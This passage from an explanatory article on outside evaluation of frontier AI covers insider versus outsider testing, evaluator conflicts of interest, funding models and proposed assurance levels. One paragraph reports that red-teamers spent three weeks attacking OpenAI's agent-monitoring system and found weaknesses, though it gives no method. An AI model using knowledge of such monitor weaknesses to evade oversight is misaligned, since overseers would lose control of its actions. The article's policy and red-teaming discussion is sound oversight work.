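These problems affect the company's own testers as much as outsiders, so they don't by themselves favour leaving the decision with the company. The company's advantage is knowledge, because its researchers watched the model develop and can run thousands of further tests overnight. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

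But outsiders with modest access have found things that insiders missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Looking for a weakness in a safeguard requires less inside knowledge than estimating everything a model can do. An outsider who finds one has shown that the safeguard is inadequate, even if they know little else about the company.

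There are also very few qualified outsiders. The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 member organisations. Reuters reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord have discussed stopping evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations and each company wanted four assessors, as OpenAI did, the six would need 24 organisations between them.

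### Money, careers and a shared outlook

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free computing credits. METR is better placed than credit rating agencies, which charge the issuers they rate, but it still depends on companies for access to each new model it evaluates. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

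The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluators share board members, funders and former employers with each other and with the industry. Much of their money comes from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

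The evaluators have a common standard for independence, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that it overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also doesn't address evaluators' hope of being invited back. Stricter disclosure would easily close the gaps on employment, consulting and job offers, but the hope of being invited back would remain as long as companies choose their evaluators.

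These ties could bias evaluators in either direction. Someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient, while someone who joined a nonprofit to prevent an AI catastrophe may raise too many false alarms. Delay also does harm, because people who defend computer networks could use a model like Astra to find flaws before attackers do. Bak-Coleman worries about capture by the industry and calls the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" claim, but the shared outlook he describes could equally make evaluators too cautious.

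A company that announces three clean reports will sound equally reassuring whether or not its evaluators share an outlook, but the reports are weaker evidence of safety if they do. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. All three will miss it only 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but they may all miss it 30% of the time if they use the same tests and look in the same places.

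### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an outside report can support. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth and highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way.

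The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible. Until they are, an outside body with the power to decide would still depend partly on the company's honesty, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's. Auditors would also need to state in their reports when their conclusions stop being valid, because a change to a model can make them out of date within days.

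Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving to or from the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and each of the obvious options has a cost:

- Charities can pay, as they often do now, but evaluators then depend on a few donors with similar views.
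- Governments can pay, but the budget then depends on politicians, and President Trump has praised the companies for policing themselves.
- Developers can pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, but a lottery works poorly with so few auditors.

A common fund looks best for work that many organisations can do, such as attacking a company's safeguards, because a second team can quickly repeat the attack. It is less suited to judgements about novel weapons, because few people are qualified to make them and nobody can safely test the answers.

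The company could still make that judgement itself while an outsider publishes a separate verdict. SecureBio is already reading Anthropic's evidence on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving the group broader rights after the review. Anthropic could start by letting SecureBio say, without asking permission, whether it agrees with the company's finding on CB-2 and how confident SecureBio is in its own view.
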